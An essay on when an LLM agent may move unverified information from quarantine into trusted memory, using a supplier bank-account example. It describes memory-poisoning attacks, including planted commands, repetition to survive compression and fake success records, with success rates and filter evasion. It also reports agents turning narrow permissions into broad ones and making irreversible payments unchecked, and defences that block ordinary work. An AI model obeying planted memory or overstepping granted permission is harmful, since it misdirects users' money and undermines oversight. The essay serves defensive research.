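# When an AI agent may promote unverified information into trusted belief

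## Why agents hold some information apart from what they believe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading web pages and email, running code, and paying invoices. Many agents keep a long-term memory, which is text they save in one conversation and consult in later ones. Memory lets an agent learn a company's procedures once rather than in every conversation. It also means that a false statement that would otherwise have affected only one conversation can mislead every later task that retrieves it.

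Saying that an agent "believes" a statement is shorthand for saying that it uses the statement as a premise without checking it again. Intelligence services, encyclopedias and computer security all have rules for when an unverified statement may count as established, and people who build agents now need such rules too.

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices finds a notice of a supplier's new bank account number on a web page that seems to belong to the supplier. The agent's memory holds the old number, and the next invoice is due in three weeks.

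### How a sentence on a web page becomes a payment

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from experience to action as a chain. The system writes part of the interaction history into memory, retrieves part of that memory when a later request arrives, and chooses an action with the retrieved text in context. In the supplier case, the history includes the text of the web page. At the writing step, a language model summarizes the page in one line giving the supplier's new account number. Three weeks later, someone asks the agent to pay the invoice, a search over memory finds the line because it resembles the request, and the agent uses it to fill in the payment form. By then the page is no longer in the model's context, so the agent sees the line but not how it got into memory.

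Memory products differ mostly in how they write to memory. Mem0 extracts facts from each new exchange, compares them with similar entries, then adds, updates or deletes entries. A-Mem keeps linked notes and revises them as related ones arrive. LangMem reworks its memories in the background. This rewriting of raw records into shorter stored facts is generally called *consolidation*.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to memory. An agent may save something because the text it is reading contains an instruction to save it; because its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells it to keep whatever seems relevant; because the conversation has grown too long and the agent has to compress it; or because it has finished a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure. The model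 uses its own judgement about what to save in every channel except the first, where the instruction specifies exactly what goes into memory.

An agent can save a claim to memory without testing whether it is true. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically don't validate what the model decides to write before storing it, and don't check where an entry came from when they retrieve it. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a line from a stranger's web page can end up beside the developer's instructions.

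Consolidation makes this worse because it tends to remove the words that mark a claim as doubtful. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) ran hedged remarks about an employee's promotion through Mem0 and LangMem. Both turned the remarks into flat statements in all ten trials, while a plain store that kept the original wording never did. Kwon also gave an access-control agent the same false claim in several wordings. The agent granted as many requests when the note cited no source as when it cited an official record. When the claim included "probably", two of the five models granted no requests and the other three granted far fewer. These tests are small and hand-built, but they suggest that consolidation removes the wording that had made the agent more cautious.

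Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, looked for a related loss on a larger scale, testing seven memory writers with each of seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims lost the limits their source had put on them. For example, a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle became "The user lives in Seattle". This happened in an average of 17.8% of cases, but the rate was that low largely because the writers often saved nothing. They kept the claim in 26% of cases, so about two thirds of the claims they kept had lost their limits. Later steps do little to catch these errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, found that a model answering from shared memory repeats an uncontested false belief almost every time.

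### Quarantine, promotion and the three verdicts

One remedy is to split the agent's memory in two. The agent first stores a new claim in *quarantine* and may not yet rely on it. The *trusted store* holds claims that the agent uses as premises without checking them again. *Promotion* is moving a claim from quarantine to the trusted store, and a *promotion rule* is the test a claim must pass to be moved. A *false promotion* occurs when a claim passes the test but is false, out of date or true only in a narrower setting.

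A rule can have three outcomes: the agent promotes the claim, rejects it, or holds it in quarantine until more evidence arrives. Ordinary memory systems lack the third option. Without it, an agent that reads the supplier's new bank account number on a page must save or discard it immediately, when it knows least about it. Quarantine lets the agent keep the number without paying into the account, and recognise it if it appears again in a more reliable source.

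Published designs divide the options slightly differently. Li and colleagues let a policy promote a claim, request evidence, keep the claim private to one agent, or abstain. The memory gate in *TRACE* (2026) can commit a record, commit it with a qualifier, quarantine it, or reject it. Committing with a qualifier is in effect a stage between quarantine and full belief. The gate also reopens a quarantined record when the missing evidence arrives.

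Most rules need *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that what an agent observed first-hand deserves different treatment from what an untrusted agent reported. The agent can do this only if it can still tell the two apart. If the supplier line loses the words "according to a web page", the agent can't distinguish it from a line that the company's accountant typed.

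How much trust a claim needs also depends on what the agent intends to do with it. The invoice agent can safely *mention* the new number by telling the accountant that a web page lists a different account for this supplier, which is true whoever wrote the page. *Reasoning* from the number is riskier because the agent might enter it in a draft payment sheet or conclude that the supplier has changed banks, though a person may still catch the mistake. *Acting* on the number, by sending money to that account, needs the most trust.

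Zhan and colleagues make a similar point with a calendar. The calendar can show that a time slot is free, but that gives the agent no reason to think the user wants to book it. Even a true claim can therefore lead an agent to do more than it should. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, accordingly separate the decision to admit a memory from the decision to act on it. The second decision requires checking both the claim's factual basis and the agent's permission to act.

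Some models already use untrusted information more readily for drafts than for actions, without being told to. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six current models as back-office agents and showed them memories labeled untrusted. When it had no trusted information to use, Claude Sonnet 5.5 relied on such a memory in none of 275 requests to pay or send something, but in 74 of 156 requests to prepare a draft. GPT-6 Luna did so in 19 of 196 requests to act and 77 of 109 requests for a draft. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined in both situations. The label seemed to have little effect on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, which went ahead in 347 of 349 requests to act and all 171 requests for a draft.

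### Five ways for a stored claim to be wrong

A thief may have written the supplier's page, but a stored claim can be wrong without anybody intending it.

In the simplest case, someone makes an honest mistake, as when the supplier's bookkeeper mistypes a digit or a user misremembers. Whether an agent saves a mistaken claim to memory seems to depend a good deal on how the speaker frames it. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) kept a user's claim fixed and varied the framing in tests of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes saved the claim in 57% of runs when the user presented it as a work procedure and in 23% when it was presented as an opinion. For OpenClaw, the rates were 77% and 7%.

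The model can also make the claim up. *HaluMem* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether memory systems invent information when they extract facts, update them or answer questions from them. On that benchmark, *MemReader* (2026) reports that the memory system Zep answered 55.47% of questions correctly, invented an answer to 21.92% and left something out in 22.62%. More subtly, the model can treat its own suggestion as the user's decision. Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of conversations in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement and the user either accepts it or moves on to something else. The agent should later act on the arrangement if the user accepted it, and ask first if the user did not. Across four models and six memory set-ups, no combination handled both conversations correctly in more than 23% of pairs.

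Stored information can also go stale. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and mentions, months later, a broken leg. Nothing contradicts the older note about cycling, but a commuting plan that relies on it is useless. The best model evaluated in the paper answered 55.2% of its 1,200 test questions correctly. Search does not help much, because the old and new versions of a fact refer to the same thing and match a query about equally well. In *StaleBench* (2026), similarity search returned the stale version 53% of the time. Bank details are a clear example of this problem, because a supplier's old and new accounts both match a query for its account details.

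Some claims hold only in a particular setting. In experiments reported in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about this for future use, and 93% of 599 notes recorded a broader permission than the user had given. On simulated high-stakes tasks afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took irreversible steps without the required check in 66% to 81% of episodes, compared with less than 1% when it had no memory. In one illustration, the agent sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Saving the raw conversation instead of a note reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, so careless note-taking explains only part of the problem.

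Finally, somebody may plant the claim on purpose, which is called *memory poisoning*. It is related to prompt injection, which hides commands in material that an agent reads. According to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, the effect of prompt injection typically disappears with the conversation, while poisoning "goes after what the assistant is allowed to remember afterwards" (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

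These causes are worth separating because a check that catches one can miss another. A date can show that information is stale, but it won't reveal a mistyped digit. Proof that the page really belongs to the supplier would stop the thief, though the careless bookkeeper's mistakes would still go undetected.

### Planted facts and hidden instructions

Dash and colleagues' study is the most systematic account of poisoning so far. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, an agent gets an ordinary task, such as reading a document or dealing with an email, and the attacker plants text in the material. The attacker controls only that material and has no direct access to the agent's memory, the system prompt or the user's messages. After the session, a language model checks whether the planted content is in the agent's memory. The researchers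 then ask a related question in a new session to see whether the content changes what the agent does. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

The percentages below give how often the planted content entered memory and, when it did, how often it affected the later session.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: then used | Hermes: written | Hermes: then used |
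|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Repetition, so that compression keeps the claim | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| Falsehood in the form of an ordinary fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |

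Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives the share of attempts that worked from start to finish. For the ordinary-looking falsehood, this is about 27% on Hermes and 0.5% on OpenClaw. Since both agents ran on the same model, the gap comes from the design around it. Hermes saves more freely, compresses its memory sooner and loads what it has saved into every session, whereas OpenClaw checks its memory only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the behaviors that make a memory useful over long tasks also make it easier to poison.

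Results from one model are limited evidence for such a conclusion. The delivery was also somewhat artificial, because for email, chat and web browsing, the agent received the planted text in a block labeled as untrusted outside data. If anything, that label should have helped the agents.

Dash and colleagues also tested four filters that other researchers had built to catch prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of the attacks with recognisable wording, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those without it. Adapting the filters to memory poisoning barely helped. One filter's overall detection rate rose from 38% to 48%, while PromptArmor's fell from 68% to 62%.

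An agent can recognize a hidden instruction by its form, because it addresses the agent and gives an order, and people who publish web pages have little honest reason to give orders to the software reading them. A planted fact has no such form. "Our account number has changed" reads the same on a thief's page as on the supplier's. The difference is who controls the account, which the agent can't learn from the sentence, so a promotion rule has to rely on something outside the text.

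### Companies that asked to be remembered

Real businesses also try to poison the memory of AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to get a company into an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in fields such as health, finance and legal services. The companies usually put the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or an authority on its subject. Ready-made website plug-ins for this purpose are freely available.

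Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred when researchers tried to reproduce it.

Even so, this case is awkward for any promotion rule because the company plants a judgement about a source. An agent that promotes "this site is trustworthy" will more readily believe everything the site publishes later, and Microsoft points out that the trust may extend to comments that strangers leave there. The judgement may be true, since some of these companies may be good sources, but the only evidence for it is the company's own word. A click also puts the prompt into the user's own message box, so a rule that trusts whatever arrives there would promote the judgement at once.

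### The supplier's new account

Motwani's experiment closely resembles the supplier example. Each simulated run covers 60 sessions of office work for a company that deals with twenty invented firms. Some details, such as payout accounts, arrive only in outside documents. With no defence, planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 93% for Llama 4 Maverick. Most of that difference arose when the models read the documents and decided what to save.

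Wording made a large difference in Motwani's test. The five models other than Llama saved something from 34 of the 290 planted texts that bluntly ordered the agent to ignore an earlier setting, but from 132 of the 250 that simply stated a new value. OpenClaw showed the opposite pattern in MPBench, where it was least likely to save ordinary-looking facts. The models in Motwani's test are newer and may have learned to distrust commands in documents, which would make plain statements of fact more likely to get past them. Motwani's planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

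Caution alone does not solve the problem, because genuine suppliers also change banks and announce it in the same words an attacker would use. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payout accounts that reached it in outside documents, and Claude Haiku 5.5 saved three. With no attacker and no defence, the two models then lacked the detail they needed for 5% and 4% of requests, respectively. In TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes giving banking details extra weight in its risk scoring, whatever their source, which seems right given what a mistake costs.

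If the agent promotes the new number without checking it, anyone who can put up a convincing page can collect the payment. If it rejects the number, the company may keep paying into an account the supplier has closed. Holding the number as unverified does little harm for three weeks, but somebody has to decide what evidence would be enough before the invoice falls due.

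## How much evidence a promotion needs

Suppose the agent has to choose today between trusting the supplier's new account number and leaving it in quarantine. Let L be the company's loss if the agent trusts a false number, and G the gain it misses if the agent leaves a true one in quarantine. How sure the agent should be depends on how large L is compared with G.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that the new number is right. Promoting it costs L when it is wrong, so the expected cost of promotion is (1 − p)L. Withholding it costs G when it is right, so the expected cost of withholding is pG. Promotion is the cheaper choice when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

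p > L/(L + G)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If paying a thief is 19 times as bad as paying late, then L = 19, G = 1 and the threshold is 0.95. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so the company does not have to put a monetary value on either mistake. If the agent's probabilities are accurate, on average no more than one in twenty of the claims it promotes at this threshold will be false.

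Medicine has had the same rule since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with G and H with L gives the promotion threshold. Doctors have not widely adopted the rule, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they use in practice.

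The rule can require an agent to act against the more likely possibility. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card transaction even though it is probably legitimate. Similarly, an agent that is 90% sure of the supplier's new number should still withhold it from trusted belief.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known loan applicant dataset came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. The invoice agent would make a similar error if it counted a late fee as a cost of withholding and also counted avoiding that fee as a benefit of paying.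 If the fee were the whole of G, this would double G and lower the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.90.

The formula assumes that the agent cannot get more evidence. For cases where more evidence is available, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and order a test in between. Ordering a test corresponds to the "hold" verdict of a promotion rule. Suppose that a phone call to the supplier always settles the matter and counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale. Calling then has a lower expected loss than withholding when p is above 0.1, and a lower expected loss than promoting when p is below about 0.995. Between those values the agent should hold the number and have somebody call, even when p has already passed 0.95.

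### Counting reports

To estimate p, the agent can start from how likely the claim was beforehand and adjust for each report. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose the agent initially gives the new number a probability of 0.3, and a source would confirm it with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4, so one confirmation turns odds of 3 to 7 into 12 to 7, a probability of about 0.63. Each further such report multiplies the odds by 4 again if the reports are independent, meaning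 that, given whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't change the probability that another source makes the same report.

| Independent reports | Odds | Probability | Expected cost of promoting (L = 19) | Expected cost of withholding (G = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | 13.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | 7.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 48 to 7 | 0.87 | 2.42 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 192 to 7 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

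After two reports the number is very probably right, but paying still has a higher expected cost than not paying. The third report raises that probability above 0.95.

These figures are invented, and a real agent will seldom have measured ones. The figure most likely to be wrong is the 0.2, the chance of a confirmation when the claim is false. It may be reasonable for honest mistakes, since two bookkeepers rarely mistype the same digit. But a thief who controls a web page can make it show any account number he likes. If most false account numbers come from such thieves, a matching page is about as likely when the account number is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the match provides almost no evidence that the account number is true.

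If the agent consults a source of this kind and finds no confirmation, that is evidence against the claim. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or one quarter, which cancels one confirmation. An agent that searches ten places and counts only the matches will therefore be too confident.

An agent will also be too confident if it multiplies the likelihood ratios for reports that copy one another. Elkan describes the same fault in naive Bayes classifiers, simple programs that treat every clue as independent. Their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, but they usually rank cases in the right order. Elkan suggests finding the best cut-off by experiment. An agent's developer could do this with past claims that have since proved true or false.

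The starting probability matters just as much. If it were 0.03, the same three reports would raise the claim's probability to only 0.66. Hume (1748), in *Of Miracles*, argued that the more unusual a reported fact is, the stronger the testimony it needs. He thought an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze "reasoned justly" in refusing to believe the first accounts of frost, although they were true. A good rule will sometimes withhold a true claim, and G is the loss when it does.

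### What withholding costs when nobody is attacking

Research on memory defences has concentrated on how many attacks they stop. *The Price of Safety* (G. Bhowmik, 2026) instead tested four defences on ordinary conversations in which nobody had planted anything. The test used the first 150 turns of five conversations from LoCoMo, a set of long dialogues with questions about them, and 255 questions that those turns could answer. The agent ran on a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Mem0 as its memory. Each setup ran three times, and only the defence changed between setups.

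Three of the four defences screened each turn before it could enter memory. A text filter looked for eight patterns typical of injected commands, a provenance check blocked anything that did not come from the user, and an anomaly detector used the model to check whether the turn was suspicious. The fourth, a reranker, ran each of the ten retrieved memories through the model separately and dropped those the model flagged as untrustworthy. There was no attack to stop, so every block or drop was a false alarm.

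| Defence | False alarms | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval where given) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Provenance check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 memories judged | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% |
| All four together | 9 turns and 1.3% of memories judged | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% |

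None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, though a test of this size could have missed a loss of a point or two. The apparent gains from the anomaly detector are probably not real. Blocking a turn changes what the agent extracts from later turns, and even the provenance check, which never blocked anything, shifted the score on one conversation by 9 points. Bhowmik reported in an earlier version of the study that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but about two thirds of that loss arose because the reranker condition used a different model from the baseline.

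However, the accuracy figures don't show how much the reranker withheld. It removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An annotator examined 50 of these drops, with the author deciding four doubtful cases, and only two had any justification in the memory's content. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question, and in three of those the agent failed a question it had answered correctly without the defence. So about one unjustified drop in sixteen led to the loss of a correct answer. This is a rough estimate of G for this task, and it is low presumably because the remaining memories often contained enough to answer from. L would need to be measured in the same way, since one false memory among ten may also make no difference.

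Bhowmik thinks the reranker made mistakes because it judged each short extracted line without seeing the question or the turn the line came from. It also judged a memory again every time it was retrieved, and dropped each memory it distrusted 2.4 times on average. Supplying the missing context might help, but Bhowmik did not test this.

A supplier's account number is a harder case than a LoCoMo answer because no other memory can replace it, as with the missing payout accounts in Motwani's experiment. LoCoMo also doesn't record where its turns came from, and all of them count as the user's, so the provenance check had nothing to reject. The check would reject a great deal of a company's incoming mail.

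Defences that block an agent's actions can disrupt its ordinary work much more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a detector's false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) reports losses below 3% for its own defence. With a rival defence, MELON, the losses were 5.4% on one model and 9.8% on another, and with a third, PI-Detector, agents completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks. These results vary too much for a company to take a single value of G from the literature, so it has to work out what its own agent would fail to do.

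### What a yes-or-no promotion throws away

Once the agent promotes a claim, it no longer distinguishes a probability of 0.951 from one of 0.9999. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed in 1961 why this is a problem. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Anyone who accepts every claim that is more than 99% likely will accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

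A trusted store has a milder form of the same problem. If it contains a hundred independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95^100, or about 0.006. On average, five are false. This does little harm while the agent uses one claim at a time, but tasks often combine several. Suppose a payment depends on five facts: the account number, the amount, the currency, the delivery of the goods and the approver's name. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.77, far below the threshold that each fact passed. To raise that chance to 0.95, each fact would need a probability of about 0.99.

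A rational promotion rule can still let errors into the store. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines a scholar who believes every claim in her book but also believes, from the record of earlier books, that it contains a mistake. She gains R for each true belief and loses W for each false one. Believing a claim that has probability p of being true is then worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, which is positive when p exceeds W/(R + W). This is the same threshold as for promotion, except that here truth and falsehood matter for their own sake. Easwaran requires only that no other set of beliefs would do at least as well in every possible situation and better in some, and a set that is certain to contain a falsehood can meet that standard.

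A yes-or-no rule can also lose evidence before promotion. If the agent judges each of the three reports about the supplier separately, starting from 0.3 each time, it reaches 0.63 three times and never promotes the number. The agent has to keep a running total in quarantine, or at least the reports themselves.

Instead of promoting claims, an agent could store a probability with each one. Philosophers of science have debated a similar idea. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient takes more evidence than accepting a claim that would do little harm if it were wrong. Critics replied that scientists should just report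 probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner answered that settling on a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

The critics' proposal would help an agent, because the same stored number could be good enough for a draft but too weak for a payment, and later reports could raise or lower it. But if the number is a language model's guess, 0.87 may be no more informative than "probably". Easwaran raises related doubts about whether people have such precise degrees of belief or follow the laws of probability. Storing a separate probability for each fact also leaves out how errors are connected. If all five facts about the payment came from one document that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all five hold is 0.95 rather than 0.77. Kwon also found that consolidation strips out words such as "probably",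 so it could easily strip out a number too.

A developer who does store probabilities should test them as probabilities. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends measures such as the Brier score when the harm from mistakes varies or is uncertain. Accuracy at a single cut-off shows only how well the agent does at one ratio of L to G. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim stored at 0.95, the squared difference is 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false.

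A workable compromise is to keep yes-or-no promotion but set a different threshold for each kind of use. If a wrong draft and a missing draft are equally bad, the threshold for drafts is 0.5 and one report is enough, while a payment needs three reports. But the agent usually promotes a claim before it knows how it will use it. If it promotes an account number at 0.63 for a draft, it must not rely on that number for a payment a month later, so the trusted store has to record which uses each claim is good enough for.

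### Refusing new information

In logic, the standard theory of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It requires the agent to accept every input and give up whatever conflicts with it. A memory system does roughly this when it overwrites the supplier's old number with whatever it read last.

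*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) drops this requirement. In its model, the agent revises its beliefs in the standard way if the input is credible and otherwise leaves them unchanged. In one version, an input is credible unless the agent's core beliefs imply that it is false. If the invoice agent's core beliefs include "we pay suppliers only into accounts in their own legal name", it will refuse an account in anyone else's name, however many pages list it.

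Refusing an input outright can discard something useful. Hansson and colleagues give the example of a statement that Australia has both a living dinosaur and a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time. Someone who hears this may reject the whole statement and so never come to believe in the tree. Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson's selective revision, from the late 1990s, lets the agent accept only part of an input. The invoice agent could accept that the page lists a new account but reject the claim that the account belongs to the supplier.

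More context can also make a claim easier to accept. In *Context-Based Belief Revision* (Schwind, 2025), Alice hears that her colleague Bob had lunch with the prime minister and doesn't believe it. When she hears that the prime minister visited Bob's institute that day, she accepts both statements together. Schwind's model permits this, while the earlier model rules it out by requiring every consequence of a credible statement to be credible too. An agent should be careful about copying Alice's reaction, natural as it is. Two statements together can never be more probable than one of them alone, so the extra detail helps only if it is itself evidence for the claim. A detail that a thief could easily add, such as the supplier's old bank closing a branch, is weak evidence that the supplier has changed accounts.

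None of these models settles which inputs are credible. The threshold L/(L + G) could be used to decide, but it fits poorly with the models' assumption that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent that believed a hundred independent claims, each with probability 0.95, would also have to believe that all hundred are true, which has a probability of about 0.006. A promotion rule can borrow the idea of refusal and the protected core beliefs from these models, but it should not let the agent promote a conclusion merely because it follows from claims already in the trusted store.

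### Trusting a stranger's word

This leaves open how much evidence a report provides when the agent knows nothing about who made it. Philosophers have debated the same question about human testimony since the eighteenth century. Hume held that we trust testimony only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. He listed reasons for suspicion that would suit a promotion rule well: the witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they claim, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully.

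Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, took the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, he thought people naturally tend to tell the truth, believe what others tell them, and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. On this view, a hearer may believe a speaker unless the hearer has a reason not to. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes this as a default rule, "Accept others' assertions", which children follow without limit and adults learn to override.

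C. A. J. Coady defended default trust against Hume. He argued that to establish from experience that testimony is generally reliable, a person would have to check a great many reports, and nobody has time to check more than a few firsthand. Checking Alice's word against Bill's, and Bill's against Carly's, only relies on more testimony. Elizabeth Fricker replied that we need only reasons to trust this speaker on this subject now, not a verdict on testimony in general. She objected that default trust licenses gullibility, since a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger just because they had no reason to doubt the blogger.

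Fricker's position also has awkward cases. Small children have no independent evidence that their parents are reliable, and Fricker exempts them from needing it. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to believe the answer despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Some philosophers therefore propose a mixed view, in which the hearer needs only modest reasons for trust, but the speaker must actually be reliable.

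For an agent, the harm an error would do settles part of this dispute. The traveller loses ten minutes if the directions are wrong, so L is small and a stranger's word is enough. An agent can likewise take a user's word for a preferred meeting time, but the blogger's word is not enough for a bank account number. Because a trusted store exists to supply premises for action, these considerations apply to it even though a philosopher might call them reasons for acting on a claim rather than for believing it. Reid's case for default trust is also weaker for agents than for people. It depends on speakers who mostly tell the truth and hearers who can often tell when they don't, whereas anyone can write a misleading page for an agent to find, and Motwani's results suggest that models differ enormously in how well they resist such pages.

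Coady's regress is a practical problem for an agent that checks one website by searching for others. To escape it, the agent needs evidence other than another report, such as a record of how often a source's earlier claims proved correct when the company acted on them.

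## Grading the source separately from the claim

Intelligence services have kept records of this kind since the Second World War, when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a two-part grade for incoming reports. NATO still uses the scheme, known as the Admiralty Code. Whoever receives a report gives it a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the claim. An analyst, often a different person, later reads the graded report and decides how much weight to give it.

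### Six letters and six numbers

Definitions vary slightly between services. The let definitions below follow a US Army field manual, as reproduced in the Wikipedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*, and the numbers have their usual labels.

| Letter | Source | Number | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable: no doubts, a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
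| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information so far | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Too little information to judge | 6 | Too little information to judge |

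B2 means "this source is usually right, and the claim is probably true". F3 means "we don't know this source, and the claim may be true". The web page with the supplier's new account number would get F3, because the agent has no history with whoever runs the page and suppliers do sometimes change banks. F is not a worse grade than E, even though it is at the bottom of the list, because it means only that the source's reliability is unknown.

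The source and the claim get separate grades because a reliable source can make a mistake, as when a careful bookkeeper mistypes a digit, and even a habitual liar can give the correct date. The grades also depend on different evidence. The letter, which grades the source, depends on how its earlier reports turned out. The number, which grades the claim, depends mostly on whether other sources confirm it and whether it fits what the grader already knows.

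If a claim's number grade already reflects the reliability of its source, an agent that also adjusts for the source's letter grade can count the same report twice. In the earlier example, a single report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability from 0.3 to 0.63. Multiplying the odds by 4 again for the letter grade would raise it to 0.87.

### Turning the grades into verdicts

The code does not rank its 36 combinations. Nothing in it settles whether a fairly reliable source with a confirmed claim (C1) is better than a reliable source with a merely possible one (A3), so anyone who wants a promotion rule has to add the ranking. For the invoice agent, part of a rule might look like this:

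| Grade | Use in a draft | Use in a payment |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Promote | Promote |
| B2 | Promote | Hold |
| F3 | Hold | Hold |
| A5 | Hold | Hold |
| E5 | Reject | Reject |

An older NATO standard gave a 5 to information that "positively contradicts previously reported information". A genuine change of bank details always contradicts the number on file, so an honest supplier with a perfect record would get A5 on the day of the change. A rule that rejected every 5 would keep the company paying into a closed account. Under the same standard, the web page's claim would be F5 rather than F3. The grader should therefore consider whether the fact is the kind that changes, because a contradiction with the record is weak evidence against a new account number but strong evidence against a new date of birth.

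### What people do with the grades

People seldom grade the source and the claim independently. According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that the grades people assign most often match in rank: A1, B2, C3 and so on. If they always matched, people would use only six of the 36 possible grades, and the number would add nothing to the letter. Miron, Patten and Halpin reported ten years later that graders may use the source's reliability as a clue to the claim's credibility, but not the reverse. Using reliability this way mistakenly counts one report twice.

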